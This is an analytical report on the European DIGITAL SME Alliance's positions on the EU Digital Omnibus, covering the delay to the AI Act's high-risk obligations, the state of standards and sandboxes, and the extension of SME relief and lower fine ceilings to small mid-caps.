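# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's position on the EU Digital Omnibus

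## The association, the AI Act and the November 2025 proposals

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, or DIGITAL SME, is a Brussels association that represents small and medium-sized technology companies to the EU institutions. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Two of the changes directly affect smaller companies. One would postpone the strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. The other would extend some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the official SME limits. DIGITAL SME argued for the postponement before the Commission proposed it, and welcomed it on the day of the proposal. The association does not appear to have made a public statement of its own on small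 mid-caps.

### Whom DIGITAL SME represents

DIGITAL SME describes itself as Europe's largest network of small and medium-sized companies in information and communication technology, and says it has more than 45,000 of them. The companies belong through 30 national and regional associations in EU member states and neighbouring countries. *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a profile on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, lists the same 30 associations but puts the number of companies at only around 20,000.

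DIGITAL SME's membership extends beyond technology associations. The six full members listed on its *Members & Partners* page include a Bulgarian association of software companies and BITMi, a German association of mid-sized IT firms. They also include CNA, an Italian confederation of craft businesses and small firms, and Skillnet Ireland, a national agency for workplace learning.

Oliver Grün is the association's President. On 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission's proposal, DIGITAL SME published an op-ed by its Secretary General, Sebastiano Toffaletti, in favour of delaying the AI Act.

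DIGITAL SME is easy to confuse with SMEunited, which represents small firms of all trades. DIGITAL SME is a member of SMEunited, but each organisation issues its own statements. When the package came out, SMEunited's President, Petri Salminen, gave a separate reaction, published by EUbusiness in *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). His statements are evidence of SMEunited's position, but at most weak evidence of DIGITAL SME's.

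By November 2025, DIGITAL SME had worked on the AI Act for more than four years, starting with comments on the Commission's first draft of April 2021. It describes its strategy as pushing for both lower compliance costs for companies and strict regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. It was therefore not opposed to AI regulation in general when the omnibus was proposed. In an earlier letter, it had asked for mandatory regulatory sandboxes, proportional fines and a standard-setting process open to small firms. It is also a founding member of Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in European standard-setting. Its reaction to the omnibus also covers standards and sandboxes.

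### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. By November 2025, the bans on certain uses of AI and the obligations for general-purpose models already applied. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or identifying people from biometric data. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and broadly, an AI system is high-risk if the safety of such a product depends on it. A provider whose system falls under Annex III but performs only a narrow or procedural task can conclude that it is not high-risk, but must document why.

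Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to check the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation, design the software so that a person can oversee it, and make sure it is robust. It also needs a quality management system (written procedures for how it develops and checks its product), an assessment that the software conforms to the Act, and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The employer that uses the software, which the Act calls a "deployer", has lighter duties.

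The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and European standards bodies write harmonised standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the ten-person firm has to work out for itself how much testing is enough, or pay someone to tell it. Certain product laws also let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) restates the rule that a manufacturer with high-risk AI in its product keeps that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements, or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt as a substitute.

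A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with the authority. It appeals to firms without a legal department because they get a regulator's guidance while the product is still cheap to change. Market surveillance authorities are the public bodies, mostly national, that check systems already on the market. They can demand documents and act against providers that break the rules.

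The European Commission found in its consultations that member states were slow to designate authorities and assessment bodies, and that companies still lacked harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools for the high-risk rules. It gave these problems as the official reason for the omnibus's changes to the AI Act.

### Two regulations under one name

The Digital Omnibus consists of two proposed regulations, and DIGITAL SME's press release draws on both. The first deals with data, privacy and cybersecurity. According to the full titles in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), it amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ePrivacy Directive, the Data Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, among others, and repeals four older laws. The second, the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act and makes small changes to the EU's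 aviation safety rules. The Commission published both alongside a data strategy and a proposal for digital "business wallets".

Besides the high-risk delay and the extension to small mid-caps, the AI Omnibus as proposed would:

- end the duty of every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understand AI well enough to work with it ("AI literacy");
- free providers from registering a system in the EU database when they have concluded that it is not high-risk;
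- let providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias;
- put the AI Office, a part of the Commission, in charge of supervising systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

The Commission prepared no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical, but it did estimate savings. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, puts them at up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half, €222.75 million, would come from the change to AI literacy. That is more than the top estimate for the delay to the high-risk rules, although the delay has drawn far more public debate.

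The AI Omnibus moved fast by EU standards, because the first high-risk date was less than nine months away when the Commission proposed it.

- **16 September to 14 October 2025.** The Commission held a call for evidence, an open request for comments ahead of the proposal. The European Commission's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) linked it to a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for SMEs. It drew 513 responses. A separate panel for small firms drew 106.
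- **19 November 2025.** The Commission published the proposal.
- **March 2026.** The Council, where national governments sit, agreed its position on 13 March. Two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9. Both preferred fixed dates for the high-risk rules to the Commission's conditional ones.
- **7 May 2026.** Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement.
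- **29 June 2026.** The Council gave its final approval.
- **July 2026.** The regulation entered into force, ahead of the original high-risk date of 2 August.

The final law also has provisions that were not part of the November debate. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) leads with a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The law also removes machinery from the AI Act's direct application. National authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a change that closely relates to DIGITAL SME's concerns.

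The proposed regulation on data, privacy and cybersecurity moved more slowly. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* shows that it was still with two committees in spring 2026. Adoption of the AI Omnibus therefore did not bring the cybersecurity measures that DIGITAL SME had praised alongside it.

### The press release of 19 November 2025

DIGITAL SME responded to the omnibus on the day it was published. The day before, Grün had discussed it in Berlin with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, and French and German ministers, on the opening panel of a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty. In its statement, *Digital Omnibus*, subtitled "A step forward, but Europe still needs its own tech stack", the association welcomed efforts to streamline digital laws and called the measures "small but meaningful steps". It gave more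 space to arguing that simplification alone will not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

Grün complained that the existing laws, though each may be justified, together burden small companies in a way that lawmakers have often overlooked. The press release then lists the measures in which DIGITAL SME saw concrete progress. The list does not include small mid-caps. Each measure is described in about a line, and some descriptions match the Commission's texts much more closely than others.

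DIGITAL SME welcomed "delayed enforcement" of the high-risk obligations, "given the lack of standards and sandboxes". The Commission had actually proposed to delay the application of the obligations, which goes further than delaying enforcement because companies have no duty to comply until the obligations apply. DIGITAL SME also linked the delay to sandboxes, but the proposal did not make the start date depend on them. The obligations were to apply a set time after the Commission confirmed that adequate support for compliance existed. The Commission named harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines as examples of such support. The list was open-ended, so sandboxes could perhaps have counted too.

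The **Cyber Resilience Act** is the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. DIGITAL SME wrote that SMEs would benefit under it from simplified requirements and from "automatic compliance" with the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. This is the hardest item on the list to find in the package. The AI Omnibus mentions the Cyber Resilience Act only among the guidelines that the Commission planned to write, on how the two laws fit together. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists it among the laws whose incident reporting would change, but changing where companies send reports is a much smaller step than simplifying requirements. The most likely explanation is that DIGITAL SME credited the omnibus with existing law. Under Article 12 of the 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's security requirements already counts, on certain conditions, as meeting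 the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

The press release is largely accurate about the single reporting point. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under several laws to several authorities. The data and cybersecurity regulation would let it file one report through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. DIGITAL SME named four of the laws involved: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA (for the financial sector) and eIDAS (for electronic identification). The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, adds a fifth, on the resilience of critical infrastructure. The relief would be limited, at least for NIS2. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the events that trigger a NIS2 report, its contents and its deadlines would all stay the same. Slaughter and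 May says single reporting would start at least 18 months after adoption, with a possible six months more if ENISA's system is not ready.

The proposal provides for an EU-level sandbox with priority access for SMEs. Under the draft article, the AI Office "may" set it up, although the Commission's introduction says the Office "will" open one from 2028. A bigger limitation is that the sandbox would be open only to systems that the AI Office itself supervises, meaning those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and those inside very large platforms or search engines. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model would normally be excluded, despite the priority for SMEs, and would have to rely on a national sandbox. DIGITAL SME did not mention this restriction.

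**AI literacy.** DIGITAL SME described a shift of the obligation "from companies to the Commission". Under the European Commission's proposal, companies would lose their general duty to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but nobody would take it over. The Commission and the member states would have a weaker duty to "encourage" providers and deployers to train their staff. Companies that use high-risk systems would keep their separate training obligations, so the relief would be largest for firms whose AI is not high-risk.

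DIGITAL SME made these mistakes in a press release written within hours of the publication of a long legal text. They do not change its general position, but they make the release an unreliable source on what the Commission proposed.

### Filings after the proposal

The press release matters more than usual because DIGITAL SME has no public formal feedback or position paper on the published proposal. The Commission took comments on its Digital Omnibus draft until 13 March 2026, according to *Consultation submission*, COMMUNIA's notice of its own comments. DIGITAL SME's list of publications, as of August 2026, includes a response to the call for evidence, which closed five weeks before the proposal was published, but no later paper on the omnibus. When Niestadt summarised the views of interested groups for the Parliament in March 2026, the only source for DIGITAL SME was the press release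 of 19 November. The association may well have pressed its case in meetings or through SMEunited, but that would leave no statement in its own name to quote.

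## Delaying the high-risk rules until standards and sandboxes are ready

MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) reports that DIGITAL SME published a report on the EU's readiness for the high-risk rules on 22 October 2025, calling for "further efforts" to have everything ready by August 2026. DIGITAL SME asked for that date to be postponed in an op-ed published a day later, Toffaletti's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (2025), and in an open letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, *Help Europe Lead in AI*.

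### The argument

DIGITAL SME's reasoning starts with how a small company proves that it has followed the law. In its letter, the association calls harmonised standards "the only clear path" for SMEs. Standards are voluntary, so the ten-person firm that sells recruitment software could design its own checks on its training data, but it would then have to convince an authority that those checks were good enough.

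The Alliance also argues that the tools for compliance did not yet exist. Toffaletti says these tools, which include standards, sandboxes, national authorities and official guidance, make compliance possible for firms without large resources.

A large provider has a compliance team and a legal budget, so it can carry on while the rules are unclear. According to DIGITAL SME, a small one must either guess what the law requires and risk expensive rework, or hold its product back. Neither the op-ed nor the letter includes a cost estimate or a survey of members to support this. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that draws on interviews with 23 AI providers, offers some outside support. It describes the time allowed for applying the standards as unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones.

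DIGITAL SME concludes that enforcement should wait for readiness, a principle that Toffaletti credits to Mario Draghi, who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness. The association wants six months between readiness and enforcement so that companies can read the standards, test their systems in a sandbox and make the necessary changes. That may be too short, because implementing a single standard takes six to twelve months, according to the article on the OECD site, and a provider of a high-risk system will need to implement several.

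### What the October 2025 figures count

By DIGITAL SME's count, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of 45 standards, and nearly half would still be missing in August 2026. In its letter, the association wrongly describes the 45 as "mandated by the AI Act", which does not prescribe a number. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, transparency and cybersecurity, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the Commission's standardisation page.

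The 45 are probably the whole work programme of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists 18 published documents and 35 in development for that committee as of July 2026, which is consistent with a total of 45 nine months earlier. The programme covers much more than the high-risk rules. For example, one of the published documents is a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, which the recruitment firm does not need in order to sell its software lawfully.

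The figure of 15 published standards therefore overstates the progress made. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, published in July 2026, as the first standard written to support the AI Act, so there were none in October 2025. Toffaletti adds that the Commission had not yet published any of the 45, presumably meaning that it had cited none in the Official Journal. The number cited is what matters to a company that wants a presumption of compliance. DIGITAL SME exaggerated how many standards companies were waiting for, but it was right that they had none to use.

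The sandbox figure was five months old. Toffaletti wrote that by May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, and it was not fully tested. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt existing sandboxes, while ten member states had not proposed the necessary legislation. In the letter, DIGITAL SME omits the date and states only that one member state has an operational sandbox. *AI Act compliance made easier* explains that the association is a partner in EUSAiR, an EU project that supports the sandboxes, so it had inside knowledge of the subject.

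Even a working sandbox reaches few companies. Spain's sandbox gave legal guidance to twelve providers of high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Any provider can follow a published standard, so the lack of standards is a much better reason for a general delay than the lack of sandboxes.

DIGITAL SME's last figure, which Toffaletti took from Commission data, was that eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated market surveillance authorities. The problem continued after 2025. In comments from February 2026, collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland wanted governments to consider a German suggestion to give them more time to settle their supervisory structures.

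### Where the tools stood in late 2026

A standard has to pass several stages before it helps a company. Experts draft it, national standards bodies and others comment on it in an "enquiry", and the members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a formal vote. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the Act accurately. The Commission can cite the standard in the Official Journal only after this check.

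The Commission first wanted the AI standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. The first high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, so even if the standards had arrived on time, companies would have had no time to apply them. CEN and CENELEC then agreed to skip the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry went well, and to leave any comments for the next version. They described this change in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), published on the same day as Toffaletti's op-ed.

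By late 2026 one standard, EN 18286, was ready. It describes how providers can set up the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October.

The other main standards were still drafts in July, including those on risk management, human oversight and dataset quality. CEN and CENELEC forecast publication of the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, for 12 January 2027 and of the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, for 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes about as long as it did for EN 18286, it will cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027. The high-risk duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Companies would therefore have about three months with the cited standard, half of what DIGITAL SME wanted, if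 the standard is not delayed further.

A comparable count of working sandboxes or designated authorities for late 2026 is hard to find. A country that opens its sandbox only on the new deadline, 2 August 2027, will leave its companies four months to use it before the duties for listed uses begin.

### Two different requests

The requests in the op-ed and the letter differ. In the op-ed, Toffaletti asks that enforcement of the high-risk obligations for SMEs begin no earlier than six months after all relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance are operational. In the letter, DIGITAL SME asks for a delay for companies of every size, until August 2027 or six months after the same tools are "fully operational", whichever is later. It adds that SMEs deserve particular consideration but does not specify what that would mean.

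The letter is undated. It refers to an analytical report and repeats the October 2025 figures, so it probably appeared on or shortly after 22 October. It is unlikely to be later than 19 November, when the Commission proposed its own delay. The letter invites signatures but lists no signatories, so it is evidence of what DIGITAL SME wanted but does not show that a coalition supported the request.

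DIGITAL SME's argument about company size supports the op-ed's request for a delay limited to SMEs better than the letter's request for a general one. If large companies can absorb the uncertainty, that is a reason to give more time to small companies but not to multinationals. The missing standards affect companies of every size, so the wider request has some basis, but DIGITAL SME does not explain why it dropped the limit to SMEs. One possible reason is that small firms often supply larger ones, and separate start dates would complicate their contracts. A delay only for SMEs would also give job applicants weaker protection whenever the employer bought its software from a small vendor.

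The duties for AI in regulated products were already due to start in August 2027, so the letter's minimum date would not have delayed them, and only the readiness condition could have.

That condition is loosely drafted in both texts. DIGITAL SME does not say who would decide when the tools are ready. It complains about missing authorities, but its condition does not require them to be in place, so the duties could start in a country that had not designated one. Because "all relevant standards" must be available, one late standard could delay every obligation, including those for which companies already had what they needed.

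### The Commission's rule and the final dates

The European Commission also proposed delaying the duties until companies had adequate support, but only up to fixed dates. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties would start six months after the Commission decided that this support was in place. For AI in regulated products, they would start twelve months after the decision. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

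The six months match DIGITAL SME's request, but there is no evidence that the Commission took the number from the association. Slaughter and May describes intense lobbying for a delay before the proposal, and DIGITAL SME was one of many groups asking for one. The Commission's condition was also easier to meet than DIGITAL SME's. Guidelines counted as support too, so the Commission could perhaps have started the countdown before the standards were finished.

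Parliament and the Council removed the condition and made the long-stop dates fixed. Under the final law, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, whether or not the tools are ready. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than those in the original AI Act, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington.

Governments that favoured fixed dates wanted predictability. Ireland considered them essential for legal certainty in its February 2026 comments. Unpredictability is a real weakness of any readiness condition, including DIGITAL SME's, because a company might learn its deadline only six months ahead. Denmark also supported fixed dates, but wanted the Commission to publish the relevant guidance at least six months before the duties began. That would have given companies much of the preparation time DIGITAL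 SME wanted while keeping the start date certain. The final law sets some deadlines for guidance, but not all are as early as Denmark wanted. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the duties for listed uses start.

The lawmakers did accept much of DIGITAL SME's factual case. In the recitals of the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they acknowledge that delays to standards and national frameworks made compliance more burdensome than expected.

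The recruitment firm is an example of how the rules differ in practice. Its software is a listed use. The table is based on the assumption that the Commission would have confirmed readiness on the day the tools became available.

| Rule | Tools ready on 1 February 2027 | Tools ready on 1 February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITAL SME's letter | August 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Commission's proposal | 1 August 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
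| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

If the tools arrive in February 2027, the final law gives the firm about four months more than DIGITAL SME's minimum. If they arrive in February 2028, the firm's duties start two months before it has the tools, which the association wanted to rule out. Under the letter's proposal, the firm would have had until August 2028.

The letter sets no latest date for the high-risk duties to start, and neither does the op-ed's request for SMEs. If the last relevant standard were ready only on 1 February 2031, the duties would start on 1 August 2031. DIGITAL SME presents the delay as a way to strengthen the Act, but if the standards bodies had never finished a relevant standard, the delay would have suspended the high-risk rules indefinitely.

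Fixed dates remove that risk but don't make the tools arrive sooner. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that lawmakers only delayed the demands on high-risk systems and left them unchanged, though they were excessive from the start. DIGITAL SME made a narrower complaint in these texts, accepting the obligations but objecting to their timing.

### ANEC's objection

ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in European standard-setting, opposed any postponement in its reply to the Commission's call for evidence. The call closed before DIGITAL SME published its report, so ANEC was not answering the association, but its objection addresses the central argument for delay. ANEC argues that harmonised standards are voluntary, so they cannot be a precondition for legal duties. It adds that the Act already sets out what companies must achieve, that companies in other regulated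 sectors are used to working while standards develop, and that the risks to consumers' safety and rights exist now.

ANEC is right that firms can legally comply without a standard. DIGITAL SME does not claim otherwise, but its texts support the reply that a ten-person firm has nobody to work out how. The firm also cannot easily ask the authorities if its country has not designated any. On this view, a delay would increase compliance, because small firms would otherwise guess wrongly or give up. This is plausible for SMEs, but it does little to justify a delay for large companies, which DIGITAL SME itself says can manage.

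The association could have made a stronger legal point by citing the product laws that let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow standards. When a standard is missing, these manufacturers may have to pay for an outside assessment, which is more than the "inconvenience" ANEC describes.

ANEC also warns that postponement would show that slow standard-setting can stall a law. It takes part in the AI standards work and blames the delays partly on inefficient management and on "obfuscation" about how to draft the standards. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a group of standards experts called the AIQI Consortium, puts more weight on the size of the task and the conflict between speed and broad agreement. Whatever the cause, tying the duties to the standards gives a company that helps write the standards, and would rather avoid the duties, a reason to delay. A long-stop date limits that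 incentive, but DIGITAL SME did not ask for one.

The association's op-ed and letter also do not answer ANEC's point about present risks, and neither proposes interim protection for people assessed by high-risk systems before the duties begin. Some effects of the delay will outlast it. Under Article 111 of the Act, systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the recruitment firm starts selling its software to private employers in November 2027 and never changes it significantly, the high-risk duties will never apply to that product, whereas under the original timetable they would have applied from the first sale.

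## Extending SME relief to small mid-caps

The AI Act makes some allowances for SMEs, such as simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Until 2026, a company lost them as soon as it outgrew the SME limits. The AI Omnibus lets it keep several of them while it is a small mid-cap.

### The size limits

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) created a category for companies just above that size. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, and is not an SME, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*.

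A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so a software firm with 500 staff, a turnover of €170 million and a balance sheet of €120 million is a small mid-cap. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide by a trade association for small technology companies, gives only the staff and turnover limits, so the firm could easily conclude from the guide that it does not qualify. Ownership can also matter, because a company in a larger group may have to include the group's figures when it works out whether it is an SME, as the European Commission's *SME definition* explains.

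The final AI Omnibus uses the Commission's limits from the 2025 recommendation. Parliament and the Council have favoured higher limits in a separate May 2025 package, which would give small mid-caps relief under other laws, including some GDPR record-keeping rules. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* reports that its committees voted for fewer than 1,000 staff, and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Mittelstandsverbund, a German association of mid-sized businesses, also attributes the limits of 1,000 staff and €200 million to the Council. The association wanted the same limits in the AI Act but did not get them. If the other laws adopt the higher limits, a company with 900 staff could be a small mid-cap under data protection rules and a large company under AI rules.

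The European Economic and Social Committee's *The Small Mid-Caps label* puts the number of small mid-caps at only about 38,000, compared with 26 million SMEs, or roughly one for every 680. The small mid-caps span all industries, and most presumably do not develop high-risk AI.

The expected savings are also small. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimates that the extension would save €2.5 million, less than 1% of the yearly savings expected from the AI Omnibus. That averages about €66 for each of the 38,000 companies. If only one in a hundred of them provides high-risk AI, those companies would save about €6,600 each.

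These figures are uncertain because estimates of compliance costs vary widely. According to Niestadt, the Commission originally put the maximum cost for companies at €10,000, and later accepted that several costs could be higher. ACT refers to Commission assessments of hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. If the higher figures are right, simpler paperwork could save companies much more than the official estimate.

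### Documentation, quality management and sandboxes

None of the reliefs removes a duty, so a small mid-cap that sells recruitment software must still do everything the Act requires of a high-risk provider.

The clearest gain for small mid-caps is in technical documentation. SMEs could already provide the information required by Annex IV of the Act on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up. Small mid-caps may now use the form too, and outside assessors must accept it. Parliament and the Council adopted this part of the Commission's proposal almost unchanged.

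The simplified form should make the documents shorter, but the company still has to cover the elements in Annex IV and do the work behind them. Article 11 provides for the form but sets no deadline for the Commission to publish it, and companies cannot use it until then. DIGITAL SME had made a similar complaint about the missing standards.

The change to quality management is weaker. Under Article 17, a provider's quality management system must be proportionate to the size of its organisation, "in particular" if the provider is an SME or a small mid-cap. The rule covers providers of every size, so a company with 600 staff could have relied on it without the new wording. The wording may still help the company if an authority disputes whether its system is sufficient.

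A more concrete form of relief is limited to SMEs. Article 63 originally let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way. The final law extends this to all SMEs without partner or linked companies. The ten-person recruitment firm, which was one employee too big under the old rule, now qualifies if it is independent, but a small mid-cap does not. The Commission's proposal was inconsistent on this point. Its introduction promised guidelines on simplified quality management for both groups, but its recital on Article 63 mentioned only SMEs. Mittelstandsverbund asked lawmakers to include small mid-caps, again without success.

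ACT also lists "priority sandbox access" among the gains for small mid-caps, but they get priority only in the EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office sets one up. The Commission's draft offered that priority to SMEs, and the final article adds small mid-caps. Priority in the national sandboxes is still limited to SMEs, under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 62*, which the AI Omnibus did not amend. The same article reduces conformity assessment fees for SMEs but not for small mid-caps.

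A company with 600 staff that builds recruitment software on another firm's model would have no priority in any sandbox. The EU-level sandbox does not normally accept such systems, and SMEs would get priority over the company in its national sandbox.

Most of the remaining changes concern guidance and do not entitle small mid-caps to anything. National authorities may direct guidance at these companies, and the Commission must consider their needs when it writes guidelines.

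### Fines for a company with 600 staff

In theory, the lower ceilings on fines make the biggest difference. For most breaches, including those of the high-risk duties, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to SMEs. Under the amended penalty rules, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the lower figure now applies to small mid-caps too.

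For a company with 600 staff and an annual turnover of €120 million, the maximum fine under the old rule was €15 million, an eighth of its turnover. Under the new rule it is €3.6 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover.

| Breach | Maximum before | Maximum now |
|---|---|---|
| Most duties, including those for high-risk AI | €15 million | €3.6 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | €1.2 million |
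| Prohibited AI practices | €35 million | €35 million |

The last row shows an exception that lawmakers made for small mid-caps but not for SMEs. If the SME rule for prohibited practices also applied to the company, its maximum fine would be 7% of turnover, or €8.4 million. Parliament probably introduced the exception. The Commission had described its proposal as extending the existing SME privileges on penalties, which cover prohibited practices, and Niestadt notes that the parliamentary committees made "minor modifications on fines".

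The new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. An image generator with weak filters could fall under it, and its provider could risk the €35 million fine even if it never intended such use.

Actual fines may be much lower than these ceilings. Authorities already had to consider a company's size and turnover when setting a fine, so a company with a turnover of €120 million was unlikely to pay €15 million for an ordinary breach. The new ceiling matters more for the worst case that the company has to report to its insurers and investors. It also matters before the high-risk duties begin, because it covers the Act's transparency rules, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026.

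### The case for the new category and the doubts about it

Supporters of the extension argue that a company should not face a sudden jump in obligations because it hired a few more people. The European Commission calls this a "cliff-edge" and says it discourages growth. ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) backed the extension while lawmakers were still negotiating. After adoption, ACT said that many of its members hope to outgrow the SME definition long before they can afford the compliance staff of a large platform.

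The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) argues that companies just past the SME limit still have the same problems with compliance, access to capital and scaling. Daniel Abbou, President of the European AI Forum, also called the rules for small mid-caps important.

The argument fits some EU laws better than the AI Act. The EU's Batteries Regulation, for example, exempts SMEs from certain duties to check their supply chains, so a company that outgrows the category takes on those duties. The AI Act does not exempt SMEs from its high-risk duties, so a provider with 249 staff has to meet the same basic requirements as one with 250. KIBV's point about capital is also hard to connect to these reliefs, which provide no funding.

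The biggest change for a company that outgrew SME status was in the maximum fine it faced. Suppose two companies each have a turnover of €40 million, one with 249 staff and the other with 250. Before the AI Omnibus, the maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty was €1.2 million for the smaller company and €15 million for the larger. Now it is €1.2 million for both. The maximum fine for prohibited practices still differs, at €2.8 million for the smaller company and €35 million for the larger.

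The change also creates a new jump in the maximum fine at the upper size limit for small mid-caps. A company with 749 staff and a turnover of €150 million faces a maximum of €4.5 million for a high-risk breach. If it hires one more person and loses its small mid-cap status, the maximum rises to €15 million. Any size limit produces such a jump, but this one is smaller than the old one, and a company of that size is more likely to have lawyers.

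In the separate package on small mid-caps, the European Parliament wanted to avoid diluting support for SMEs and to have EU support follow a "think small first" principle. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) asked in its article whether the new small mid-cap category would bring real relief or only another layer of rules. In its formal opinion on the Digital Omnibus, however, the EESC supported simpler documentation, reporting and procedures for these companies.

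The concern about dilution applies more to some kinds of relief than others. Lowering the maximum fine for a company with 600 staff does not hurt a company with ten, except perhaps by removing a small competitive advantage. Sandbox places, however, are scarce, and larger companies can usually write better applications. Lawmakers avoided most of this problem by keeping priority access to national sandboxes for SMEs.

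The Commission also has to design one documentation form for both start-ups and companies with 700 staff. If the form requires everything a larger company can reasonably provide, it will be too long for a start-up.

Niestadt reports that SMEs responding to the Commission's call for evidence wanted support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than changes to the law. A new legal category for small mid-caps does not meet that request. Even ACT, which got the extension it wanted, complains that most of the practical tools and templates it asked for are still missing.

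Niestadt lists the extension among the parts of the AI Omnibus that concern BEUC, the European consumer organisation. One reason for such a concern is that a faulty AI system does the same harm to a rejected job applicant whatever the size of the company that made it. The reliefs leave the applicant's legal protection in place, but a lower maximum fine gives the company less reason to respect that protection.

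Lawmakers took some account of these doubts. The Commission wrote in its draft recital that the Act's measures for small operators "should be extended" to small mid-caps. In the final version, Parliament and the Council added that this should happen "where appropriate" and without weakening the Act's protections. They also opened the recital by noting that most EU companies are SMEs, and that most of those are micro or small.

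### What can be inferred about DIGITAL SME

Neither DIGITAL SME's November press release nor Niestadt's account of its views mentions small mid-caps. If the association gave an earlier opinion, it was most likely in its answer to the Commission's call for evidence, because the call referred to the needs of small mid-caps. Any comments it made on the separate May 2025 package could also include one. Without such a document, it is unclear whether the association supports or opposes the extension.

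The release's failure to list the measure is weak evidence that DIGITAL SME opposes it. The release also omits the simplified quality management rules for all SMEs, which the Commission proposed on the same day. Those rules would directly help DIGITAL SME's members, and the association probably had no objection to them.

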